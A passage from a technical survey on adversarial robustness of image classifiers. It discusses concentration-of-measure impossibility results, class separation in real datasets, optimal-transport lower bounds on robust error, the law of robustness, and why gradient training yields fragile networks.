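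Concentration can also make even the lowest robust error in H high, and the VC rates for robust learning guarantee only that the learner's robust error approaches that minimum.

### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the question around and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. Their inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and the attacker can move them by a Euclidean distance of r. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with a volume of at most

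C × exp(−rD),

where C is the volume of the region in which the classifier predicts that class.

To see why, let S be the set of points at which the classifier predicts the class and withstands every attack. The region of volume C then contains S expanded by r. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the D-th root of the expanded set's volume is at least the D-th root of the volume of S plus the D-th root of the volume of a ball of radius r. Since the region fits inside the ball of radius 1, the volume of S is at most C × (1 − r)^D, which is below C × exp(−rD).

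For D = 3,072 and r = 0.01, S can fill at most 0.99^3072 of the region, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion, the same factor as for the cube with sides of 0.99. In high dimensions, a class can have an exponentially small volume just by staying slightly away from the edges of its region.

Pal and colleagues call such classes concentrated, which is confusing because concentration of measure is the reason for the impossibility results. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them localized. Localization alone is not enough for robustness, since two classes could occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ within 2r of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier that predicts each class everywhere within r of that class's set has a robust error of at most δ + γ. If an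 input starts in its class's set and is more than 2r from all the others, moving it by at most r leaves it within r of its class's set and more than r from the others.

One of their examples is on the sphere of radius 1, where Shafahi and colleagues had also proved an impossibility theorem. The first class lies within 0.1 of a pole, measured along the surface, and the second is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The theorem gives no limit for the first class because its density is unbounded. A single flat cut separates the two classes. For D = 3,072, a cut 0.8 from the pole still classifies practically all inputs correctly after they are moved by up to 0.6. Concentration of measure helps here because it puts nearly all of the second class close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole.

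The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but does not generally provide a way to find it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that the classes in real image collections are strongly localized, but consider it generally intractable to check whether the classes are also separated.

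## Whether real image data meet the assumptions

The concentration theorems limit robustness only for concentrated inputs, and Pal and colleagues' guarantee requires well-separated classes. Images with many pixels need not meet either condition, so researchers have tried to measure both properties on standard image datasets.

### Measuring concentration

Let h(α, r) be the smallest probability an error set can have after it expands by r, given that its probability was at least α before expanding. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, any classifier with a standard error of α has a robust error of at least h(α, r). For photographs, h is hard to compute because nobody knows the distribution P and there are far too many sets to search.

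In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated probabilities by counting sampled images and searched only simple families of sets. Each candidate set is everything outside T boxes if the attacker has a per-pixel limit, or a union of T balls if the limit is on Euclidean distance. Uniform convergence has to hold for both the candidates and their expanded versions, because otherwise the search could find a set that avoids the sampled images by luck. They proved that the estimate approaches h as T grows, if the sample contains at least T⁴ images. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, the results did not carry over to new images.

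Their search for boxes is a heuristic that groups the most densely packed training images into clusters, draws a box around each and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. If an error set came close to a dense cluster, expanding it slightly would take in the whole cluster.

On CIFAR-10, the best error set found contained 5.9% of test pictures, and 18.1% after an expansion by 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust error of about 53%, but its standard error was also higher, at 12.7%. With α raised to match that standard error, the estimated lower limit on robust error was 29%, far below 53%. On MNIST at r = 0.3, the limit was 8.3% and the trained network's robust error was 10.7%, so the network seemed close to the best possible.

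That conclusion changed when Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead of boxes. An expanded half-space is also a half-space, so the original and expanded sets both have VC dimension D + 1, and a simple formula gives the distance from any picture to the set. Their candidate directions were the principal components of the pictures, with the entries raised to various powers. They first tested both methods on simulated normal data with 784 coordinates, where the isoperimetric inequality gives the exact answer. If an error set contains 5% of the probability and expands by one standard deviation, the smallest probability the expanded set can contain is 26.0%.

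| Data | r | Boxes, before and after expansion | Half-spaces, before and after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 784 coordinates | σ | 6.2% → 89.8% | 5.2% → 26.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.8% → 10.2% | 5.2% → 5.6% |

The expanded set contains the original one, so for a standard error of about 5% on CIFAR-10, the limit at 8/255 must lie between 5% and roughly 6.3%. A better estimate could therefore change the limit only slightly. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey has a standard error of 6.4% and a robust error of 24.7%. Concentration can explain only a small part of the difference between those two errors.

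Such small growth is not surprising when the attacker has a limit per pixel. Even if CIFAR-10 pixels were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, an error set that depends on one pixel would grow only from 5.2% to about 6.7%. The Euclidean results are more informative about photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that grows from 5.1% to 5.8% at a Euclidean distance of 0.49, whereas with independent normal pixels every set of that initial size would grow to at least 63%. Real pixels are correlated, so pictures vary widely along a few directions, such as overall brightness, and a set at the far end of such a direction is far from most pictures.

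These estimates don't use the labels, so they would be the same if the CIFAR-10 images were relabelled at random. The corresponding classifier is wrong on a half-space and agrees with the true function everywhere else, and it exists in theory whatever the true function is. So the measurements show that concentration does not rule out a robust classifier for these images, but they don't show that the true label stays the same under the perturbations allowed to the attacker, which depends on how far apart the classes are.

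### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues searched for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by at most r can make two images identical only if the distance between them is at most 2r.

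| Collection | Usual r | Closest training pictures with different labels | Closest test and training pictures with different labels | Half the distance between training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, the figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, half the distance between the classes is greater than the usual r. The smallest ratio is on SVHN, where half the distance is about 1.5 times r.

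If all possible pictures in different classes, not only the sampled ones, are more than 2r apart, then the argument behind Pal and colleagues' guarantee shows that a perfect robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. Its scores are distances, so a small change to the input changes them only a little. But computing them requires knowing every picture that could belong to a class. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule uses only the training pictures, and Prach and Lampert's analysis gives an idea of how many it might need.

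Yang and colleagues use this result to argue against the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap because the weak features have normal distributions and the one robust feature sometimes disagrees with the label. Their theorem also requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the two class means. If image classes are separated by much more than the attacker can move an image, neither condition holds, and the drop in accuracy after adversarial training must have another cause.

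The researchers suspected poor generalization. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 50 percentage points higher on training data than on test data. They then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both improved, the earlier network had not reached an unavoidable limit. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best TRADES network's robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but its standard accuracy stayed near 85%, compared with 94% after ordinary training. These results support poor generalization as an explanation, but dropout did not eliminate the loss of standard accuracy.

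### The lowest robust error as a matching problem

A good robust classifier can still exist when classes come closer than 2r in a few places. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) showed how to find the lowest robust error in such cases. If an attacker can turn two inputs with different labels into the same input, any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The number of errors is therefore at least the number of such pairs we can find with no input in common.

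Four equally likely points lie on a line: A at 0 (red), B at 1.5 (blue), C at 3 (red) and D at 6 (blue). The attacker can merge two points if they are at most 2r apart.

| r | Pairs with different labels that the attacker can merge | Largest choice of pairs with no point in common | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none | 0% |
| 1 | A–B, B–C | A–B | 25% |
| 1.5 | A–B, B–C, C–D | A–B and C–D | 50% |

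At r = 1 there are two dangerous pairs, but both include B, so a classifier that gets B wrong can still get the other points right. It can label everything up to 4.5 red and everything beyond that blue. The classifier is then right wherever the attacker moves A between −1 and 1, C between 2 and 4, and D between 5 and 7.

With two classes, the bound is always exact for a classifier whose regions can have any shape. By Kőnig's theorem, the smallest number of points the classifier has to give up equals the largest number of pairs with no point in common. The perturbation sets of the remaining red points then don't overlap those of the remaining blue points, so the classifier can label all of these sets correctly.

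The same problem has a formulation in terms of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Suppose the two classes are equally frequent, and moving probability from a red point to a blue one is free if the attacker can merge the two points and costs 1 per unit otherwise. If the cheapest plan costs C, the lowest robust error is

(1 − C) / 2.

At r = 1, half of the red probability can move from A to B without adding to the total, while the other half has to move from C to D and counts in full. The total is therefore C = 1/2, which gives an error of 25%, as in the table.

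With three or more classes, finding the lowest possible error requires looking at larger groups of examples as well as pairs. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a conflict hypergraph, which records every group of differently labelled examples that the attacker can turn into the same input. A linear program then finds the lowest error for a classifier that may output a probability for each label.

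Suppose there are three equally likely examples, one from each of three classes. If the attacker can turn any two of them into the same input, but not all three, the classifier can give both possible labels a probability of 1/2 at each shared input, for an error of 50%. If the attacker can turn all three into the same input, the probabilities of the three labels there add up to at most 1, so the error is at least two thirds. The number of possible groups of examples rises quickly with the number of classes, so Dai and colleagues also derived lower bounds that take less computation because they ignore large groups or combine the results for two classes at a time.

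*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended these calculations to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most networks minimize in training. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If an attacker can make two equally likely examples with different labels identical, the best classifier gives each label a probability of 1/2. Its error is 0.5, but its cross-entropy is log 2, about 0.69. A lower bound on error also holds for cross-entropy but is weaker than necessary.

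They computed the new bounds for 200 handwritten digits, 50 each of 1, 4, 7 and 9. For small r, considering groups of up to three classes instead of only pairs made little difference. When they limited the change to each pixel, the bound rose in steps, as it does for the four points on a line.

The computed limit is zero on full image collections at the radii that benchmarks use. Yang and colleagues cite this result, and the distances they measured explain it. No two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are closer than 0.212, so an attacker cannot merge any of them unless r is at least 0.106, or about 27/255. Below that radius, the conflict hypergraph has no connections, and the lowest possible robust error on these pictures is zero for both ten classes and two. Prescott and colleagues likewise describe the transport bound as close to zero for attackers who can change each pixel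 only by a limited amount.

### Why a sample can hide the true limit

These zeros hold for particular sets of images. Mahloujifar and colleagues pointed out that Bhagoji and colleagues had not related the limit for a sample to the limit for the distribution it came from, and the two limits can differ greatly.

In a hypothetical dataset of 50,000 pure-noise pictures, each of the 3,072 values is uniformly random between 0 and 1, and a coin flip decides each label. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new pictures, even without an attacker. But any two of the 50,000 pictures almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value, so by the measure of Yang and colleagues, the classes are better separated than those of any real dataset in their table. An attacker cannot make any two pictures identical unless r exceeds 0.45. Below that, the computed lower limit on error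 is zero, although the true limit is 50%.

Let h* be the best classifier for the true distribution and R* its robust error. The limit computed from a random sample is, on average, at most R*. The expected share of robust errors that h* makes on the sample is R*, and the best classifier for the sample makes at most as many errors as h*, usually fewer, because it can adapt to the sampled pictures. The computed limit is the training error of RERM when every possible classifier is allowed. That class has infinite VC dimension, so uniform convergence gives no bound on the gap between the training error and the true error.

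More data may not close the gap completely. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three classes, each concentrated at one point, where the attacker can only just bring all three points together, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. If one point moves away even slightly, the attacker can merge only the other two, and the lowest error drops to 1/3. The paper shows that for an attacker with a fixed radius, the lowest error can jump downward in this way as data approach their true distribution, but not upward.

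If the attacker instead faces a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, there is a bound on how much worse the classifier that does best on the sample can do on the true distribution. In high dimensions, the general bound shrinks like n^(−1/D), where n is the number of pictures and D is the dimension. For D = 3,072, halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as many pictures.

The half-space estimates of concentration do not have this problem. Prescott and colleagues used one half of the pictures to choose each half-space and the other half for the count, so their 6.3% is an ordinary test result with a small sampling error. No such check exists for class separation. Yang and colleagues compared test pictures with training pictures, but the noise pictures would pass that comparison too.

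Real classes differ from noise in that ordinary networks label about 95% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so the classes cannot overlap much before an attack. The measurements don't show whether unseen pictures of, say, a frog and a ship could come within 0.063 of each other in every value. This seems unlikely, mainly because such a pair would look nearly the same to a person, but the distances in a sample cannot confirm that judgement about how people see.

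### The same pictures at different resolutions

CIFAR-10 and MNIST pictures are tiny, and the theorems predict the most trouble when D is large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore varied the resolution while keeping the content the same. They used three collections: VegSeed, with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and size, they trained four types of network in four ways, for a total of 192 networks. The four ways were training without a defence, adversarial training, and two methods that clean up the picture first.

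The space a class takes up can be measured by fitting a box around its pictures, with sides along the principal components. The box's volume is written as exp(−λD), where D is the number of pixel values in a picture, so λ is 0 for a cube with sides of 1 and rises as the box shrinks. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. The typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05, and its volume from about 10^−1,067 to about 10^−35,000.

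Much of this shrinkage affects the whole collection, not just individual classes. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a sharper picture, so all photographs together also fill less of the space. For the whole VegSeed collection, λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31, while the difference between a class and the whole collection grew only from 0.37 to 0.60. The number of pictures also affects λ. At 96 pixels D is 27,648, and a box fitted to fewer pictures than that has no volume, so about 100 altered copies of each photograph were made to get 30,000 per class. That is only slightly more than the number of dimensions, so the box still comes out too small. For normally distributed data, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels and almost nothing at 32.

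Even with generous corrections, the classes are far too small for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. If a class fits into a box of volume exp(−λD), its density must reach at least exp(λD) somewhere. Let m be the mean squared change per pixel value, so that r² = Dm. The guaranteed share of vulnerable inputs is then no more than

1 − exp( D(λ − πm) ) / (2π√(Dm)).

This is positive only if πm is at least about as large as λ. With λ = 0.80, m would have to be about 0.25, which means changing a typical pixel value by half its full range. Actual attacks on these networks succeeded with m below 0.001, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

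The networks were still vulnerable. For each size, the table gives the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The Euclidean distance r is calculated from the mean squared change m as r = √(3 × side² × m).

| Collection | Measure of the change | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared, in millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
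| VegSeed | Euclidean distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared, in millionths | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Food-30 | Euclidean distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared, in millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| ResynthDB | Euclidean distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as D grows. This is true in all three collections if the change to the image is measured by its mean square, which fell by a factor of 15 for VegSeed. But the Euclidean distance was greater at 400 pixels than at 64 in every collection, although in two of them it fell before rising. An attacker limited to a fixed Euclidean distance would therefore find the largest pictures harder to attack than the smallest.

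The theorems use Euclidean distance, but mean squared change is a better measure of how visible an alteration is, because the distances between pictures grow roughly in proportion to the side length, or about sixfold from 64 to 400 pixels. For classes spread evenly over the cube, the Euclidean distance needed should stay about the same at every size, so the mean squared change should fall by a factor of 39. If the larger pictures were copies of the small ones with every pixel repeated, the mean squared change would stay the same and the distance would grow sixfold. The measured networks fall between these two cases.

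The VegSeed comparison also mixes two architectures, because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. On Food-30, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size, and the mean squared change still fell by a factor of almost six.

They also looked at attackers who want one particular wrong label. On VegSeed, forcing that label took on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio was no lower at 400 pixels than at 64. They proved that the extra change needed disappears as D grows, but the proof assumes the same bounded density that their measurements contradict.

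A larger D does not force a classifier to become more fragile by either measure. A classifier for pictures with 256 pixels a side could first average each four-by-four block of pixels, then apply a network trained on the resulting 64-pixel pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need a change at least as large as the one needed to fool the small network alone. On VegSeed, the best 64-pixel network withstood about nine times the mean squared change that defeated the best 256-pixel one. The combined classifier would lose some standard accuracy, since the networks for small pictures were typically less accurate on unaltered ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. The averaging argument suggests that much of it comes from the networks, which use fine detail that a small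 change can alter.

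## Vulnerability caused by model size, training and limited computation

The measurements on real images suggest that neither concentration nor overlapping classes forces networks to be as vulnerable as they are. Other explanations attribute the vulnerability to the network or its training algorithm. The network may have too few parameters to fit the data robustly, or gradient training may tend to find a fragile fit. A robust solution may also take too long to compute, and the network may rely on features that an attacker can easily erase.

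### The law of robustness

A model with n parameters can usually fit n labels exactly, since this amounts to solving n equations with n unknowns. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that a smooth fit, meaning one with a small Lipschitz constant L, takes about D times as many parameters, where D is the input dimension. If the score at an input is 1 and L = 10, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.1 to bring the score to zero.

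The theorem concerns noisy labels. Let the label y lie between −1 and 1, and let g(x) be its average value at the input x. The noise level σ² is the average squared difference between y and g(x), so even someone who knew g would have a mean squared error of σ² on new data. A model with a training error of σ² − η, for some η > 0, has therefore fitted part of the noise. With high probability, every such model in a class with p parameters satisfies

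L ≥ η × √(nD/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors.

To see why, write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise. Expanding the squared error of a function f and dropping a term that is never negative gives

training error ≥ [ average of zᵢ² ] − 2 × [ average of zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) ].

The first average is close to σ². The noise has mean zero at every input, so the average of zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero. A training error of σ² − η therefore requires the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) to be at least about η/2, so f has to match the noise.

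A single smooth function is very unlikely to fit the noise by luck. Suppose the inputs have length about 1 and are concentrated, like D independent normal coordinates with variance 1/D. A function with Lipschitz constant L then varies by only about L/√D around its mean, and the mean contributes almost nothing because the noise averages out. The average of zᵢf(xᵢ) is typically no larger than L/√(nD), and the chance that it reaches η/2 is about exp(−η²nD/L²), ignoring a constant in the exponent. A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a finite list of about exp(p × a logarithm) functions closely approximates all of them. For some function on the list to fit the noise, the list must be long enough to offset the tiny chance that any one function does, so p must be at least of order η²nD/L², and solving for L gives the law.

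For an arbitrary function with values between −1 and 1, the chance of matching the noise is about exp(−η²n), without the factor D in the exponent. A VC bound depends only on the number of labelings that a class can produce on n points, not on how its functions behave between those points. The law of robustness takes this behaviour into account, and this adds the factor of D.

### The law applied to MNIST

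MNIST has n = 60,000 training pictures with D = 784 pixels each, so nD is about 47 million. The two-layer network of Zhang and colleagues could memorize any labels for these pictures with only 2n + D = 120,784 parameters. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note that if the data lie on a curved surface inside the input space, the dimension of that surface can replace D. Li and colleagues cited an estimate of about 10 for the dimension of handwritten digits.

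| Parameters p | √(nD/p) with D = 784 | √(nD/p) with 10 in place of D |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.2 |
| 120,784 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| 47 million | 1 | 0.1 |

These figures show how L scales with p, but the theorem guarantees much less. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants, in which L is at least

(η/512) × √(nD/Q),

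where Q is p times a logarithm plus a small term for the confidence level. The size of η depends on how noisy the labels are. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. For two classes with labels ±1 and errors at random, this makes σ² about 0.13, and η cannot be larger than that. With η = 0.1, the guaranteed value of L on MNIST stays below 0.5 however few parameters the network has.

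Even as a scaling rule, the law runs against the classical advice to keep capacity small, but the two are compatible because the law applies only to models that fit the noise. With 60,000 examples, a VC guarantee is useful only if d is well below 60,000, whereas a smooth fit of noisy labels needs up to 784 parameters per picture. If g is smooth and simple, a small network can represent it without fitting the noise.

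Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used VC dimension to measure the capacity needed for robust fitting. A class of networks that can fit any labels on n inputs may have a VC dimension of only about n log n. If the class must also give the right label throughout a ball around each input, its VC dimension is at least of order nD.

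The factor D comes from a small construction. We place D points around a location in the input space, one along each coordinate axis, at a distance of r/√D. We then put a + input and a − input on opposite sides of the location, barely more than 2r apart, so that their balls of radius r almost touch. By choosing the direction of the line between the two inputs, we can put any selection of the D points in the + ball and the rest in the − ball. A class that robustly fits every such pair therefore shatters the D points, and with n/2 pairs far apart it shatters nD/2 points. For MNIST this is about 24 million, so any VC bound for such a class is vacuous. However, the argument requires the class to fit every arrangement of inputs and labels, while a network in practice has to fit only one dataset, whose labels follow patterns.

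### Which assumptions the law needs

Besides noisy labels, Bubeck and Sellke's law requires weights that are not extremely large and inputs drawn from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of several. They constructed three-layer networks that violate the law when the weights are unbounded. Even one unbounded parameter can give a class enormous capacity, as with the classifiers based on sin(ax).

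For two-layer networks, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured a bound that holds however large the weights are: a network with m hidden units that fits n noisy labels has L at least of order √(n/m). Such a network has about mD parameters, so this is the same formula as before. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, with inputs that are normally distributed or uniform on a sphere.

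Shmalo's proof uses the kinks that ReLU units create in the network's output. Each unit's kink lies along a flat surface, where the slope jumps by an amount set by that unit's weights. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between −L and L, so no jump can exceed 2L. A smooth function can therefore be written with moderate coefficients, even if the network produces it with huge weights that partly cancel. Only the number of distinct surfaces matters, so redundant units do not help. Shmalo also constructed a smooth fit with 2n hidden units for well-separated inputs in high dimensions, so the required width of order n is about right in that case.

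Peter relaxed the assumption about the inputs to allow distributions with heavier, exponential tails. The original rate still holds if Q is at most 61n, but this excludes the networks of most interest, which have p near nD. For those networks, the lower bound on L drops to order η√D × n/Q, so a smooth fit might need only about n√D parameters, or 1.7 million for MNIST instead of 47 million. Peter constructed distributions on which the weaker bound is correct up to a constant, but only for Q above about 268 million times n.

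Wu and colleagues dropped the concentration assumption and proved two bounds for inputs in a ball of radius 1. The first is of order η√(n/p), so about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. As support, they cite networks with a million parameters that can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, for which nD is 154 million. This is consistent with the earlier finding that photographs are much less concentrated than images with independent pixels would be.

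Wu and colleagues' second bound, of order η × n^(1/D), holds for models of any size. If n inputs share a ball in D dimensions, many of them have a neighbour within a distance of about n^(−1/D), and a function that fits different noise at two neighbours must be steep between them. For MNIST, n^(1/D) is 1.014, so the bound has no practical effect. Raising n^(1/D) to 2 would take 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data can hurt robustness and suggest removing some of it or adding extra input coordinates. But their conclusion applies only to models that fit the noise, and a model that averages over noisy neighbours benefits from having more of them.

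All these results are lower bounds on L, so a network that is large enough may still be fragile. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. Random-features models, in which only the last layer learns, stay fragile at every size. In the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights barely move from their random starting values, some networks become robust once p reaches the order of nD.

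### From smoothness to robust test error

The law of robustness describes how steep a fitted function must be, but not how many new inputs an attacker can alter to cause errors. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the connection between the two, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem.

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and a training error of σ² − η. An attacker who moves inputs by up to r changes each output by at most Lr, so the robust training error is at most

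(√(σ² − η) + Lr)².

Every function has a squared error of at least σ² on new data, even without an attack. If the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1, then σ² = 1. With a training error of 0.25 and Lr = 0.2, the robust training error is at most 0.49, but the robust test error is at least 1. Fitting noise smoothly produces this gap between robust training error and robust test error, which is one way robust overfitting could arise.

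The Rademacher complexity of functions with Lipschitz constant L limits how large this gap can be, so a large gap requires a large L. When More and colleagues considered all such functions, they obtained a bound of the same order as Wu and colleagues, n^(1/D). When they considered only functions with a small robust loss, they obtained a bound that depends on r and, for fixed r, stops growing with n at order 1/r. Neither bound contains p, so neither shows that larger networks have lower robust test error.

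### A version for classifiers

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a constant changes L but none of its labels. von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced L with class stability S, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. This also covers classifiers with discontinuous scores. For a finite class, they define p as the logarithm of the number of classifiers and assume that p is at least n. If every classifier in the class has an error of at least R*, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at most R* − η satisfies

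S < max( C₁ × √(p/(nD)), C₂/√D ),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on η and on how concentrated the inputs are. With p ≈ n, the average distance is therefore at most of order 1/√D, and a distance that does not shrink with D requires p to be of order nD. The proof also needs mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions. For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues need Lipschitz scores again and divide the average size of the score by L.

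The concentration assumption restricts this result because it rules out stable classifiers with balanced labels. An input's signed distance to the decision boundary is positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance changes by no more than the input moves, so on concentrated inputs it stays within about 1/√D of its mean. If the classifier gives each label to half of the inputs, the signed distance is positive for one half and negative for the other, so its mean must also be of order 1/√D. The same then holds for S, whatever the number of parameters. A stable classifier with balanced labels is possible only if the inputs come from a mixture, for example with one concentrated group for each class. von Berg and colleagues remark that their framework extends to mixtures.

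They also trained fully connected networks with up to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. To estimate S, they increased the strength of an attack until the label changed. On CIFAR-10, S rose with network width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did, although test accuracy was only around 50%. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and networks with step-function activations on MNIST showed a similar increase with width. These results support the idea that size helps robustness, but the experiments did not vary n or D, so they do not test the formula. S is also an average, so it can be large even if many inputs lie close to the boundary.

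### Networks with random weights

Other theorems describe networks before any training. The simplest case is a linear classifier with random weights. Its score at an input x is typically about as large as the length of x, and its weight vector has a length of about √D. Moving x by roughly 1/√D of its length can therefore flip the label. For CIFAR-10, this is 1.8% of the image vector's length.

Earlier papers had proved that random fully connected ReLU networks have adversarial examples at about the same distance. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this to convolutional networks and showed that a single gradient step finds such an example with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

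- the score at x is at most a constant a in absolute value;
- the gradient of the score at x has a length of at least C;
- within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

If an attacker follows the gradient downhill from a positive score for a distance of 2a/C, the score falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the label flips. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow much from one to the next. It also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but includes smooth versions of it.

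This result holds the input fixed and treats only the weights as random, so unlike the concentration theorems, it needs no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. But the labels of an untrained network are meaningless, so the theorem shows only that networks normally start out fragile and that training has to remove this fragility. VC theory's guarantees cover all members of a class at once, so they do not describe a typical member.

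### What gradient training prefers

When many networks fit the training data perfectly, the training algorithm determines which one we get. If gradient descent on the usual losses runs long enough, it tends towards networks with small weights for a given margin, where the margin is the smallest score on the correct side across the training examples. Researchers call this kind of tendency an implicit bias, and it often helps standard accuracy.

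Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that this bias can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved a similar result for clustered data, where the trained network also classifies new inputs well. Both papers study two-layer ReLU networks trained with infinitely small gradient steps, on inputs or clusters nearly at right angles to each other.

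A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres have length √D and are exactly at right angles. Two networks give every centre a score of 1 on the correct side:

| | One hidden unit per class | One hidden unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| What a unit responds to | The sum of its class's 50 centres | Inputs close to one centre |
| Total size of the weights | 14/√D | 200/√D |
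| Change needed to flip a centre's label | √D/10 | At least √D/2 |

The total is the sum, over all units, of the length of the incoming weights times the outgoing weight. The first network achieves the same margin with weights 14 times smaller, so the bias favours it. But an attacker can defeat it by moving an input slightly away from all 50 centres of its own class and slightly towards all 50 centres of the other. These small changes add up, as they do against the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues.

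A VC bound gives the same guarantee to any two classifiers from the same class with the same training error, so it cannot reflect this preference. Frei and colleagues' results also cover networks with many more parameters than the data require. A network can therefore meet the size requirement of the law of robustness and still be fragile because of how it was trained.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

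The VC guarantees for robust learning bound the number of examples needed, not the running time, and the analysis of the bagging learners counts each run of RERM as a single step. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn took running time into account in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). They first proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. They then constructed a two-label task that a simple linear classifier solves when there is no attacker. Few examples are needed to identify a robust classifier for this task, but no efficient algorithm of a certain type can find one, even for small perturbations.

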